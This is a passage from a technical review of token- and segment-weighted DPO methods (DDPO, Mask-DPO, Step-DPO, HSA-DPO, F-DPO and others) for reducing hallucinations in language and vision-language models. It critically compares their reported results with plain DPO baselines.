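| Muffin | 109 | 49 | 24 | 38 |
| VQAv2 only | 95 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with plain DPO | 84 | 32 | 17 | 17 |
| VQAv2, then corrections with DDPO | 81 | 32 | 11 | 21 |

The last two rows correspond to rates of 57.5% and 55.5%. Yu and colleagues read the difference as an advantage for DDPO, but it is only three responses. Even if the two models' verdicts differed on only those three, all three would favour the same model by chance one time in four. Position errors fell by six and number errors rose by four. Object errors, the type annotators corrected most often, did not change.

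The difference may be even smaller on long descriptions, where the case for weighting is strongest. Of the 146 items, 96 come from MMHal-Bench, which consists mostly of questions with short answers, and the other 50 ask for long descriptions. On MMHal-Bench, plain DPO produced 52 hallucinated responses and DDPO produced 50. If the same judgements went into both totals, plain DPO produced 32 hallucinated responses on the long descriptions and DDPO produced 31. Leaving random image cropping on during training added six hallucinated responses, twice the overall effect of the weight.

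It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the weight on corrected segments. Yu and colleagues don't specify whether their plain DPO run divided by length or used the same β. If it didn't divide by length, the two runs differed in scale as well as in how they weighted the corrected segments.

The correction data had a much clearer effect, reducing the count from 95 to 84 and object errors from 50 to 32 without a special loss. Yu and colleagues also trained on 2,200 human rankings of whole responses from another project, LLaVA-RLHF. With only 200 corrections, their model matched the hallucination rate of one trained on about ten times as many rankings. The two datasets differ in more than the form of the label, but the gap in the amount of data needed is large. Corrected pairs already achieve much of the purpose of segment weights, because the shared opening cancels and the two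 responses have nearly the same length, style and content, leaving plain DPO few incidental differences in wording to learn from.

Results on other abilities were mixed. On LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers against a reference, the finished model scored higher than Muffin in conversation (93.1 against 89.3) but lower in detailed description (75.3 against 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 against 97.7). Yu and colleagues did not run plain DPO on this benchmark, so the lower scores could come from the corrections, the VQAv2 step or the weight. VQAv2 accuracy was 80.0% with DDPO, with plain DPO and with neither. However, the model had just trained on VQAv2, so this is weak evidence that it kept its abilities on tasks that no stage of training targeted.

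### Giving the other words no weight

As γ grows, the unchanged words' share of the weight shrinks towards zero. In the limit, the weighting becomes a mask that removes unmarked tokens from the loss. For corrected pairs, a mask has one clear advantage over a finite weight: the shared opening has zero weight in both responses, and normalising cannot change that. The disadvantage is that if a token's weight also scales its KL penalty, as Huang and colleagues argue, masked tokens have no penalty. Because all tokens share the model's parameters, training on the marked tokens can change the model's predictions for the others, and nothing in the loss limits that change.

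*Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mask for a different problem. Its preference pairs contain independent answers to factual questions, and the better answer is usually still partly wrong. Plain DPO raises the probability of the false sentences in the chosen answer and lowers that of the true sentences in the rejected one. The preference label is wrong for these sentences, which is worse than a diluted label.

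To build the pairs, they sampled 32 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and had an annotation model, ANAH-v2, judge every sentence. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest share became the rejected one. The masked preference gap is

Δ = Σ q (correct sentences of y_w) − Σ q (incorrect sentences of y_l)

As a result, a true opening sentence shared by both answers no longer cancels out of the loss. It counts only in the chosen answer, so training raises its probability.

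Gu and colleagues compared the masked loss with plain DPO on the same data, averaging five repetitions. Before training, 49.2% of the sentences in the model's answers to 177 test questions were correct. Plain DPO raised this to 68.4% and the mask to 77.5%. ANAH-v2, which scored these answers, had also labelled the training data, so they repeated the test with FactScore, which checks individual facts. The FactScore results were 19.4% before training, 23.4% with plain DPO and 25.6% with the mask. The gains were much smaller on FactScore, but on both measures the mask's additional gain was about half the size of plain DPO's. By ANAH-v2's count, the masked model produced more correct sentences than the plain DPO model (548 against 447) and fewer incorrect ones (161 against 206), so its higher score did not come simply from writing less.

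This is the strongest direct result for marking errors, and it comes from a setting where plain DPO's signal was partly wrong. But the marks have to be good. In the same test, SePO, which selects tokens with a separately trained model, scored 58.5%, ten points below plain DPO. The source of the answers mattered more than the mask. Mask-DPO reached only 59.4% when the training answers came from a different model. When the chosen answers came from the same model but with a reference document in its prompt, the result was 39.4%, worse than no training.

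The effect on other abilities was mixed. Scores rose on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (84.9 to 86.2), and on GPQA's science questions (26.8 to 31.8). They fell slightly on two programming tests and by five points on MATH, a set of competition problems (52.7 to 47.7). Gu and colleagues describe the overall effect as marginal, but the drop on MATH is hard to call marginal. The results don't include plain DPO, so they don't show whether the mask made that drop larger or smaller.

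For images, *Stop learning it all to mitigate visual hallucination* (Yoon, Song and Park, 2025) computes the loss only on the wrong phrase and its replacement. If a model reads a clock as "11:20" and the correct answer is "15:26", only those tokens enter the loss. The method, TL-DPO, adds a second loss that compares the correct answer's log-ratio given the full image with its log-ratio given a copy with the relevant object covered. This pushes the model to base its answer on that object.

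On LLaVA-1.5, TL-DPO reduced the share of responses with a hallucinated object from 66.8% to 20.1%, and the masked loss alone reduced it to 14.6%. But the effect of the mask remains unknown, because Yoon and colleagues did not train plain DPO on the same pairs. They compared their results with those of models trained on other datasets, including the corrections of Yu and colleagues (44.6%). They justify the mask with a proof that dropping the unmarked tokens changes nothing, but the proof assumes that the entire difference in reward lies in the marked phrases, which is most of what it is meant to show.

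Their results on general abilities vary by model. Scores on all four general benchmarks rose for LLaVA-1.5 and the newer InternVL-2.5, but fell by 0.9 to 3.6 points for Qwen-VL-Chat. A Llama 3 model lost 7.3 points on LLaVA-Bench and hallucinated in slightly more of its responses (7.1%, up from 5.5%).

### Contrasting a single step of reasoning

In mathematics one wrong step usually spoils everything after it, so correcting a phrase and leaving the rest in place rarely works. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, cut the solution at the first error. They built each pair as follows:

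1. The model solves a problem in numbered steps, and they keep solutions with a wrong final answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected text.
3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before the error. They keep continuations that reach the right answer and take the first step of one as the chosen text.

The correct steps shared by both responses become part of the prompt, and the loss is ordinary DPO on the first wrong step and its replacement. This is equivalent to giving the tokens in those two steps a weight of 1 and all later tokens a weight of 0. The shared steps don't need a weight because their terms would cancel in the loss anyway.

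*GPO* (2025), which trains on critical steps of reasoning, includes a theorem that shows how such a contrast can act as a weight even though the loss contains none. The theorem assumes that the preference between two steps follows their advantages, where a step's advantage A is how much better the step is than the reference model's average from the same point. The optimal model is then the same as if training had multiplied each step's log-probability by exp(A/β). With β = 0.1, a step that raises the expected reward by 0.2 has a weight of 7.4, compared with 1 for a step that makes no difference. GPO combined with DPO beat plain DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1.1 to 6.7 points.

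Lai and colleagues compared Step-DPO with plain DPO using 5,000 pairs. On MATH, which has 5,000 problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. A 72-billion-parameter model scored 61.7%, 62.5% and 64.1%. Step-DPO's advantage over plain DPO is about 40 problems for the small model and 80 for the large one. When GPT-4 wrote the corrected steps, the small model reached only 55.1%, about the same as with plain DPO. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the model assigns to text it would not have written itself. The same concern applies to the human corrections in DDPO, although those are only short phrases within the model's own text.

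The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a broad shift towards preferences between steps and credits it with more faithful reasoning. An independent test of Step-DPO was less encouraging. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues evaluated two models released by Lai and colleagues and trained two more with the Lai group's code and data. They compared these with plain DPO and with their own method, which keeps every step and weights each one by a reward model's score. The results below are percentages correct on MATH.

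| Starting model | Before | Plain DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Step-DPO looks far better than plain DPO here, mainly because plain DPO did so badly. For the Qwen2 model, Lai and colleagues measured 55.0% after plain DPO, while Xu and colleagues measured 20.0%. This 35-point difference is much larger than any gain from weighting in either study. It may be partly because Xu and colleagues used a β of 0.05, while Lai and colleagues used 0.4 for their smaller models. Step-DPO's advantage over such a weak baseline is little evidence that weighting helps.

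Lai and colleagues tested Step-DPO only on mathematics, so their results don't show how it affects other abilities. Even within mathematics, the benefit often did not extend to problems outside the training distribution. On two sets of harder problems of this kind, Xu and colleagues found that Step-DPO lowered accuracy in five of eight comparisons with the starting model and raised it in two.

Full-Step-DPO also helps to show how strong the emphasis should be. It weights each step of a chosen solution in proportion to exp(γr), where r is the step's score between 0 and 1 and γ (not the segment weight in DDPO) sets the strength. For rejected solutions it reverses the sign, so that low-scoring steps weigh more. At γ = 0 all steps have the same weight, and as γ grows the loss concentrates on a single step, much like Step-DPO. Accuracy was highest at intermediate values of γ. Xu and colleagues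 used γ = 0.5 for their main results, which gives one step at most 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. This emphasis is mild compared with DDPO's factor of 5, and even more so compared with a mask.

### Errors that are hard to mark

All of these methods rely on an error having a location in the text, which an omission lacks. Suppose a photograph shows a black dog on a grey sofa beside a lamp, and the model writes "A black dog lies on a grey sofa." Every word is correct, but the sentence omits the lamp. An annotator could object only to the full stop, which comes too early. FDPO would raise the probability of the whole sentence. Mask-DPO would exclude the pair from training, since it discards pairs in which the rejected answer has no incorrect sentence.

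Annotators often correct a hallucination by deleting it. If the model invents a lamp, the annotator removes it, and the corrected response is shorter. Data built only from hallucinations therefore contains many deletions and few additions, and extra weight on the edits strengthens whatever the model learns from that imbalance. Some results fit this concern. When Gu and colleagues tested Mask-DPO on writing biographies, the model's FactScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, but the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2. FactTune, an earlier method that uses the plain DPO loss on different data, scored 38.0% with 15.9 correct facts.

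The two CHAIR rates for TL-DPO's masked loss also suggest that the model mentions fewer objects after training. If each affected response had exactly one hallucinated object, LLaVA-1.5 would have mentioned about 5.3 objects per description before training and 2.4 after it. That assumption is crude, but Yoon and colleagues report no measure of coverage that would test this. Yu and colleagues' final model mentioned fewer than half as many objects as GPT-4V. When they fine-tuned it on GPT-4V's longer descriptions, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects as before, and its hallucination rate rose from 55.5% to 75.3%.

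An error can also run through several sentences. If a model mistakes a dog for a cat, it may go on to mention "the cat" three more times and then its whiskers. Only the first mention misreads the image, and the rest follow from it. An annotator who marks them all gives one mistake several times the weight, and training then partly discourages the model from being consistent with its own text. The harm is probably limited, because the model gives the later mentions a high probability and their gradients are small. Step-DPO avoids the problem by discarding everything after the first error, but this also discards any unrelated mistakes further on. *Step-Controlled DPO* keeps the later errors. It creates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a chosen step, so the model still learns from what follows, but the original error isn't marked separately from the errors it causes.

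Correcting one segment can make the text after it wrong. Suppose a description reads "He is holding a tennis racket and waiting for the serve", but the object is really a frying pan. If the annotator changes only the object, the rest of the chosen response no longer makes sense. Plain DPO trains on that text at full weight, DDPO trains on it at a fifth of the correction's weight, and masking excludes it, which is an argument for masking. If the annotator rewrites the rest of the response as well, nearly every token counts as corrected. DDPO then loses its emphasis on the correction, because the segment weight cancels when all n tokens carry it: γ/(γn) = 1/n.

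The words before an error can matter too. A description that continues "Next to the sofa there is also a" must then name an object, whether or not one is visible. In the token-by-token version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues derived, a token's ideal log-ratio depends on the rewards it leads to later as well as on its own, so these words should share the penalty for the error. A corrected pair cannot penalise them because they are the same in both responses, so they cancel in plain DPO, and a mask leaves them out. To learn to stop before "Next to", the model would need a pair in which the chosen response stops there.

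## Weighting errors by severity

A segment weight gives every marked error the same emphasis, so getting a sofa's colour wrong counts as much as describing a person who isn't in the room. Some researchers have tried scoring how serious each error is and including that score in the loss. This should focus training on mistakes that would mislead a reader.

### From sentence scores to one weight

The main example is HSA-DPO (hallucination severity-aware DPO). The pipeline in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* uses other models in place of human annotators:

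1. A vision-language model describes photographs from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed annotations of objects and their positions, or answers questions that require reasoning about an image.
2. GPT-4 or GPT-4V checks a sample of these responses sentence by sentence. For each wrong sentence it gives the type of error (object, attribute or relationship), a reason and a severity score. For descriptions, GPT-4 works from Visual Genome's annotations instead of the image.
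3. The researchers fine-tune an open vision-language model on this feedback, which gives them a cheap detector.
4. The detector checks a larger set of responses, and LLaVA-1.5 rewrites each flawed one to remove the errors. The rewrite becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one.
5. The loss multiplies the rejected response's log-ratio by its average severity.

A minor error (1 point) concerns a detail that barely affects the overall picture. A moderate one (2 points) is noticeable but leaves the scene understandable, and a major one (3 points) changes the viewer's understanding of the scene, for example by inventing an important element. Correct sentences score 0. If s_j is the score of sentence j and T is the number of sentences in the rejected response, then

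S = (1/T) · Σ s_j

loss = −log σ(β[ℓ_w − Sℓ_l])

The researchers estimate that the pipeline costs $600 for 16,000 pairs, compared with $1,600 for GPT-4V and $4,800 for human annotators. On their own human-labelled test set, the detector found wrong segments with an F1 of 88.2, against 74.4 for GPT-4V with two examples in its prompt. The detector classified errors with 74.3% accuracy. Neither the F1 nor the accuracy measures whether its severity scores, which the weight depends on, agree with people's.

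### An average below one

If a five-sentence description invents a person, the worst kind of error, but is otherwise correct, its sentences score 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so S = 0.6. Plain DPO has S = 1, so the published formula gives this description a weaker penalty than plain DPO would. At the start of training, the push on the rejected response is 60% as strong. If the one error were minor, the push would be 20% as strong.

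The penalty exceeds plain DPO's only if the severity scores add up to more than the number of sentences. A five-sentence description would need two major errors, for example, and few descriptions are that bad. The weakest captioning model in *HalDec-Bench* got 26.6% of its sentences wrong, and even if every error were major, the weight would average about 0.8.

The formula ranks pairs as intended when the responses are equally long, since a major error gets three times the weight of a minor one. But length also affects the weight. The same invented person gives S = 1.5 in a two-sentence answer and 0.3 in a ten-sentence description. The researchers divide by T to stop long responses from scoring high just because they have more sentences, but this also lets correct sentences dilute the penalty for a wrong one.

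A weight below 1 also has effects unrelated to severity. As with DPO-Shift, it makes the chosen response less likely to lose probability. If both responses share an opening, S = 0.6 gives that opening a net coefficient of +0.4, so training raises its probability. The push on the rejected response starts weaker but lasts longer, because the loss flattens later. With S = 0.6, β = 0.1 and the chosen response's log-probability unchanged, this push becomes stronger than plain DPO's once the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by about 16.

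Any advantage over plain DPO could therefore come from lower weights overall rather than from the severity scores. Giving every pair the same weight, equal to the average S, would separate the two explanations, but the published ablation doesn't include this run. The loss also depends on the exact values of the scores, although a severity scale only ranks errors. Doubling every score would keep the ranking but turn 0.6 into 1.2, and training would then lower the probability of the shared opening instead of raising it. The loss also fails the partition-function test.

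The documentation of the code released with *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* confirms that only the rejected response is weighted by default. The released data already includes the score, but the documentation does not explain how to calculate it. If the average covered only wrong sentences, the description with the invented person would have a weight of 3 instead of 0.6. The initial push on the rejected response would be five times as strong, and the shared opening's coefficient would be −2. Scores below 1 can only come from an average that includes correct sentences.

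### The original comparison and a re-run

The ablation in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* varies the loss and the data separately. All runs start from LLaVA-1.5. The CHAIR column is the response-level rate on Object HalBench, and the last column is GPT-4V's rating of hallucination severity, from 0 to 3.

| Training | CHAIR | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | Severity |
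| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.3 | 36.4 | 51.0 | – |
| HSA-DPO | 5.3 | 13.4 | 47.3 | 0.60 |
| Plain DPO, same pairs | 6.7 | 15.5 | 47.8 | 0.65 |
| Coarse feedback from GPT-4V | 17.0 | 27.3 | 53.6 | 0.67 |
| Rewriting without detection | 42.1 | 32.4 | 52.1 | 0.79 |

Plain DPO on the rewritten pairs achieves 97% of HSA-DPO's total reduction in CHAIR and 91% of its reduction on AMBER. Severity weighting adds the remaining 1.4 points on CHAIR and 2.1 on AMBER. (The abstract reports total reductions of 76.3% and 36.1%, but the values in the table give 89% and 63%.) The AMBER gain is about 21 of 1,004 descriptions. Between two independent samples of that size, a gap at least this large would arise by chance nearly one time in five, though a paired test might be more sensitive because the two models described the same images.

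HSA-DPO also improved on plain DPO for a second model, Qwen-VL-Chat, lowering CHAIR from 14.3 to 11.0 and AMBER's hallucination rate from 19.7 to 19.0. Coverage was slightly lower with HSA-DPO for both models, so some of the gain may come from mentioning less.

The severity ratings are the closest test of whether the weight makes training concentrate on the worst errors. If it does, average severity should fall faster than the number of flawed responses. Average severity fell by 8%, while the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucinated object fell by 14%. The comparison is rough because GPT-4V rated errors of every type and AMBER counts only objects, but the figures don't suggest that HSA-DPO removes severe errors first.

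The training data mattered far more than the severity weight. When LLaVA rewrote responses without being told what was wrong, the CHAIR rate was barely better than the untrained model's. Coarse feedback worked better, but its CHAIR rate was still three times HSA-DPO's. Coarse feedback also raised coverage above the starting level, whereas both runs on the detected errors lowered it by three to four points, probably because a rewriter given a list of errors often just deletes them.

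The pairs also limit which errors training can fix. HSA-DPO improved most over the untrained model on the existence and number of objects, and least on relations and actions. The researchers attribute this partly to the scarcity of relationship errors in their data. Weighting individual pairs cannot fully make up for that scarcity.

Neither method showed signs of harming other abilities. The LLaVA-Bench score rose from 72.5 to 79.3 with plain DPO and to 80.5 with HSA-DPO. F1 on POPE's hardest set of questions stayed at 84.5 with plain DPO and rose to 84.9 with HSA-DPO.

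Alqahtani and colleagues later independently compared the two losses on the same 8,386 preference pairs, which were released with HSA-DPO. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 with each loss, using the same settings, including β = 0.1.

| Training | CHAIR, response level | CHAIR, object level | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage | POPE F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53.00 | 15.72 | 35.90 | 51.70 | 84.18 |
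| Plain DPO | 37.67 | 11.98 | 25.20 | 49.90 | 83.88 |
| HSA-DPO | 38.00 | 11.74 | 25.10 | 50.00 | 83.91 |

The weight no longer gives an advantage. The response-level rates are consistent with a test of 300 responses, in which 113 would be hallucinated with plain DPO and 114 with HSA-DPO. In a test of that size, the original gap, 6.7 against 5.3, would be about four responses.

Both losses reduced coverage by nearly two points. On POPE, both raised precision from 89.9% to about 90.7% and lowered recall from 79.1% to 78.1%, so the models had become slightly less likely to say that an object was present. F1 fell as a result, but by too little to mean much given the errors in POPE's labels.

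Alqahtani and colleagues did not replicate the original exactly. They used a smaller model than the original's, which had 13 billion parameters, and went through the data once, whereas the released code defaults to two passes. Plain DPO also did much worse here than in the original, so most of the shortfall does not come from the weight. They trained each version only once and report no confidence intervals, so the results cannot rule out a benefit of a point or two. The results do show that the benefit does not reliably appear when someone else trains on the same pairs.

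### Errors the model cannot recognise

Xu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, keep HSA-DPO's formula but change the score. Their method is HD-DPO (hallucination-differentiated DPO). GPT-4V marks the wrong sentences in a response and makes minimal corrections. The model under training then gets each wrong sentence back, together with the image, and has to say whether it contains a hallucination:

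- If the model recognises the error, the sentence scores 0.5.
- If it recognises the error only after reading GPT-4V's explanation, the sentence scores 1.
- If it still does not recognise the error, the sentence scores 1.5.

A sentence's score rises by half for each error type beyond the first, but only 6.1% of wrong sentences have more than one type. Invented or misidentified objects multiply the score by 1.2. The response's weight is the average score of its wrong sentences, with longer sentences counting for more.

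Leaving out the correct sentences removes the dilution. If the model fails to recognise the person it invented even when given the explanation, a five-sentence description has a weight of 1.5 × 1.2 = 1.8, three times its weight under HSA-DPO's published formula. If the model recognises the error immediately, the weight is 0.6 under both formulas.

"Severity" here measures how firmly the model maintains a mistake, which may have little to do with how badly the mistake would mislead a reader. A wrong colour scores 1.5 if the model firmly maintains it, while an invented person scores 0.6 if the model readily acknowledges the error. This scale is defensible because an error that the model can already recognise may take less training to remove. But HSA-DPO's scale has a different aim, and good results with one scale are not evidence for the other.

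HD-DPO also changes the data and the image processing. Xu and colleagues add noise to each image and keep the 5,000 of 23,000 images whose descriptions worsen most. During training, they multiply the numerical features of the relevant image regions by the severity weight. They describe this as directing attention to those regions, although a weight of 0.5 shrinks the features. Their ablation on LLaVA-1.5 adds one change at a time. MMBench is a general multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning, and higher scores are better.

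| Training | CHAIR, response level | MMHal-Bench hallucination | MMBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.3 | 58 | 63.3 |
| Plain DPO, random images | 6.1 | 51 | 63.7 |
| Plain DPO, selected images | 5.6 | 49 | 63.9 |
| Severity weight in the loss | 4.5 | 44 | 64.3 |
| Severity weight on image regions too | 4.1 | 41 | 64.0 |

Plain DPO on corrected responses again accounts for nearly all of the fall in CHAIR. Weighting the loss lowers CHAIR by another 1.1 points, about as much as in the original HSA-DPO comparison. On MMHal-Bench, the weight has a larger effect relative to plain DPO's, but a five-point difference there is only about five of 96 answers. MMBench scores held steady throughout. Xu and colleagues don't report coverage, so the weighted model may have improved partly by describing less. They also didn't train with a constant weight, so it is unclear whether the severity scores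 themselves matter.

### Severity as a margin

A margin avoids several of these problems. It leaves both log-ratios with a coefficient of 1, so a shared opening still cancels, and a pair with a positive margin never gets a smaller gradient than it would under plain DPO at the same preference gap. Alqahtani and colleagues tested a severity margin in the same study, but they multiply it by β, so even the largest margin, 0.5, raises a pair's starting gradient by only 2.5%. The increase for minor errors is 0.8%, so the loss hardly distinguishes minor errors from severe ones.

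The two margin runs had response-level CHAIR rates of 36.00 and 40.33, compared with 37.67 for plain DPO (lower is better). Both runs used the same loss but different pairs. Two AI judges reviewed the released pairs, and a pair was kept if either judge approved it. LLaVA then tried to repair the rejected rewrites. The judges rejected 568 pairs in the first run, where they saw only instructions, and 1,254 in the second, where they also saw two worked examples.

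By these counts, at least 6,564 original pairs passed both reviews, about four fifths of each training set. Yet the two results differ by 4.3 points (13 responses in 300), three times HSA-DPO's original advantage over plain DPO on LLaVA-1.5. Whether the remaining pairs or chance caused this difference, the runs provide little evidence about the margin itself.

For text models, *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) uses a margin 200 times as large. Its method, F-DPO, has only two levels of severity, because GPT-4o-mini labels each response as either factual or hallucinated. Under the labelling prompt, a single unsupported claim or missing critical fact makes the whole response "hallucinated", so a wrong date counts as much as a wholly invented answer.

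F-DPO makes two changes to plain DPO. If the annotator preferred a hallucinated response to a factual one, it swaps the two. It then subtracts a margin of 100 from the preference gap whenever the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is not:

loss = −log σ(β(Δ − 100))

The margin applies to 20,000 of the 45,000 training pairs, and the other pairs keep the ordinary loss. Some of the training pairs contain errors that a language model inserted into correct answers.

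The published training settings omit β, so these figures assume β = 0.1. At the start of training, the margin doubles a pair's gradient, which raises these pairs' share of the total step size from 44% to about 62%. The effect is larger later, when the preference gap reaches 50: plain DPO's step factor has fallen to 0.7% of its maximum, but with the margin it is still at 99.3%. Training with the margin keeps pushing these pairs apart at almost full strength until the gap approaches 100.

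Chaduvula and colleagues tested the two changes separately on five models. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before | Plain DPO | Swapping only | Margin only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 17.6 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
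| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 26.0 | 23.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 | 6.8 |

Plain DPO made four of the five models less factual than before training, presumably because annotators sometimes preferred fluent but false answers. Swapping the labels on those pairs corrects them, and it helped every model. This method changes the data and uses no weights.

The "margin only" column mixes the two effects. The formula gives a pair a margin of −100 when its chosen response is hallucinated and its rejected response is factual. This reduces the pair's gradient almost to zero, so the margin also effectively removes wrongly labelled pairs from training. Comparing "both" with "swapping only" is a fairer test of the margin, because the labels are already correct. In that comparison, the margin reduces the hallucination rate by 2.8 to 19.6 points for four models and raises it by 0.4 points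 for Gemma.

These are much larger gains than any severity weight has shown for images. But a margin this large makes training push much harder overall, as well as emphasising factual errors. Plain DPO with a smaller β, or with the same margin on every pair, might achieve some of the same improvement, but Chaduvula and colleagues tried neither. They varied the margin and report that 20 already gave much better results than plain DPO. The smallest margin they tried was 2, four times the largest used by Alqahtani and colleagues.

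In one comparison, repeated with three random seeds, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had a hallucination rate of 41.3% with plain DPO and 29.2% with F-DPO, with standard errors below one percentage point. Chance in training is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, which reflects the combined effect of swapping and the margin.

A more serious concern is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the answers. Its scores correlated well with human ratings (0.8), but a model can still learn the judge's particular habits. The results on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, are somewhat reassuring because its multiple-choice questions need no judge. Qwen2.5-14B chose the single correct answer to 50.0% of them before training, 47.2% after plain DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

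On AlpacaEval, a public set of 805 general requests, the differences were much smaller. F-DPO had a lower hallucination rate than plain DPO for six of seven models, but most rates were already below 5%. The exception was Qwen3-8B, which had improved by more points than any other model on prompts like those in training. Its hallucination rate on AlpacaEval was 3.0% with F-DPO, 2.0% with plain DPO and 1.7% before training. GPT-4o-mini judged 6.0% of its answers inadequate with F-DPO, compared with 3.0% with plain DPO. That share fell for the other six models.

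## Estimating which tokens matter

Most preference data records only which response won, so a method that weights tokens needs its own definition of an important token. The published definitions have little in common. Depending on the method, the important tokens are those on which two models disagree, those that affect the model's later predictions, those near the start of the response, words that both responses share, words that draw a judge's attention, or words that describe something visible.

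### Six definitions

TIS-DPO relies on a probability gap. As Huang and colleagues describe it, the method compares how likely two models find the same token after the same text:

g_t = log π₊(y_t | x, y_<t) − log π₋(y_t | x, y_<t)

π₊ is a model that favours good responses, and π₋ is one that favours bad ones. Developers obtain both by training or prompting. If a sofa is grey, π₊ should give "grey" a higher probability than π₋ does, and the gap marks that word as important. This works only if the two models already give different probabilities to the words that matter. SePO, a related method, trains one model with DPO on part of the data and contrasts it with the reference model, so its token weights depend on what that first run learned. SePO did worse than plain DPO in Gu and colleagues' test.

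TI-DPO measures sensitivity instead. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, take the model's most confident prediction for the last token of a response and compute how strongly it depends on each earlier token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. If L is the logit of that prediction and e_t the embedding of token t, then

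I_t = Σ_k |∂L/∂e_t,k|

w_t = λ · I_t / ΣI + (1 − λ) · P_t

P_t is a bell curve over positions, centred on the middle of the response, with a standard deviation of a quarter of its length. It is meant to offset a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a text. The main experiments use λ = 0.7. The formula does not use the preference label. The last token of a response is often a full stop or an end marker, and a word can affect how confidently the model predicts that token without affecting how good the response is.

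D²PO weights tokens by position alone, giving earlier tokens more weight than later ones. With an illustrative decay of 2% per token, the hundredth token would have a weight of 0.14. TI-DPO instead uses a bell curve, which gives the first token about 14% of the weight of the middle one. Emphasising early tokens may be a mistake for image descriptions, since LLaVA-1.5 hallucinated far more often in later claims than in the first.

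OTPO, from Li and colleagues, looks for words in one response that have a close match in the other. It treats the comparison as a transport problem: how to move one response's tokens onto the other's at the lowest cost. The cost M_ij of pairing token i of the chosen response with token j of the rejected one is the distance between their representations in the model's last layer. OTPO then finds the amounts Γ_ij that minimise

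Σ Γ_ij M_ij + ε₁ Σ Γ_ij log Γ_ij + ε₂ · (a penalty for token totals far from 1)

The ε₁ term spreads the pairings out. A token's weight is the sum of its pairings, rescaled so that each response's weights add up to the length of the shorter response. Li and colleagues compare this to majority voting, because different answers to the same question tend to repeat the part that answers it and vary elsewhere.

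AttentionPO uses the starting model as a judge. Huang and colleagues show it both responses without the preference label and ask it to name the better one as "A" or "B". They measure how strongly the verdict token attends to each response token in the model's last layer, average this over the attention heads, and repeat the process with the responses in the opposite order. They scale the weights to average 1 within each response. Language models tend to attend heavily to a text's first token whatever it is (12.6% of the total for one of their models), so they give that token an average weight instead. The loss uses the weights in the same way whether or not the judge agrees with the preference label.

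Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Cat-PO*, define importance as relevance to the image. A token's score s combines how much attention it pays to the image, how tightly that attention focuses on a few regions, and how similar the token's embedding is to the visual features of those regions. The weights are

chosen response: w = λ_ref + tanh(s)

rejected response: w = λ_ref + 1 − tanh(s)

where λ_ref is a base weight. Visible things therefore count for more in the chosen response, and words with little support in the image count for more in the rejected one.

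These methods also differ in when they set the weights. AttentionPO takes them from the starting model, and Cat-PO computes them once before training. TI-DPO recomputes them for every batch, and Zhao and colleagues' Se-DPO also changes them during training. Updated weights can adapt as the model learns, but learning them from the loss is risky. When Zheng and colleagues trained the mix of Cat-PO's three scores along with the model, the hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench was 50%, compared with 42% for a fixed mix. They suggest that the learned mix fitted noise because DPO doesn't directly supervise it.

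### One pair under three definitions

The table shows the weights of three words in each of the two descriptions from earlier, "A black dog lies on a grey sofa" (chosen) and "A black dog lies on a red sofa" (rejected). The early-position weights decay by 10% per word. The image column leaves out the base weight and uses assumed scores of 0.65 for "dog" and "grey", 0.34 for "a" and 0.30 for "red", in line with the similarity scores Zheng and colleagues show for nouns and articles.

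| Word | Early position | Semantic matching | Image relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dog" | 0.81 / 0.81 | high / high | 0.57 / 0.43 |
| "a" before the colour | 0.59 / 0.59 | high / high | 0.33 / 0.67 |
| "grey" / "red" | 0.53 / 0.53 | lower / lower | 0.57 / 0.71 |

Weighting by early position gives the colour about half the weight it has in plain DPO. The extra weight goes to the shared opening, which cancels between the two responses, so for this pair the method amounts to plain DPO with a smaller β. Semantic matching also favours the opening, because its words have identical representations in the two responses and match exactly, while "grey" and "red" do not. This moves weight from the word that decided the preference to words that cancel.

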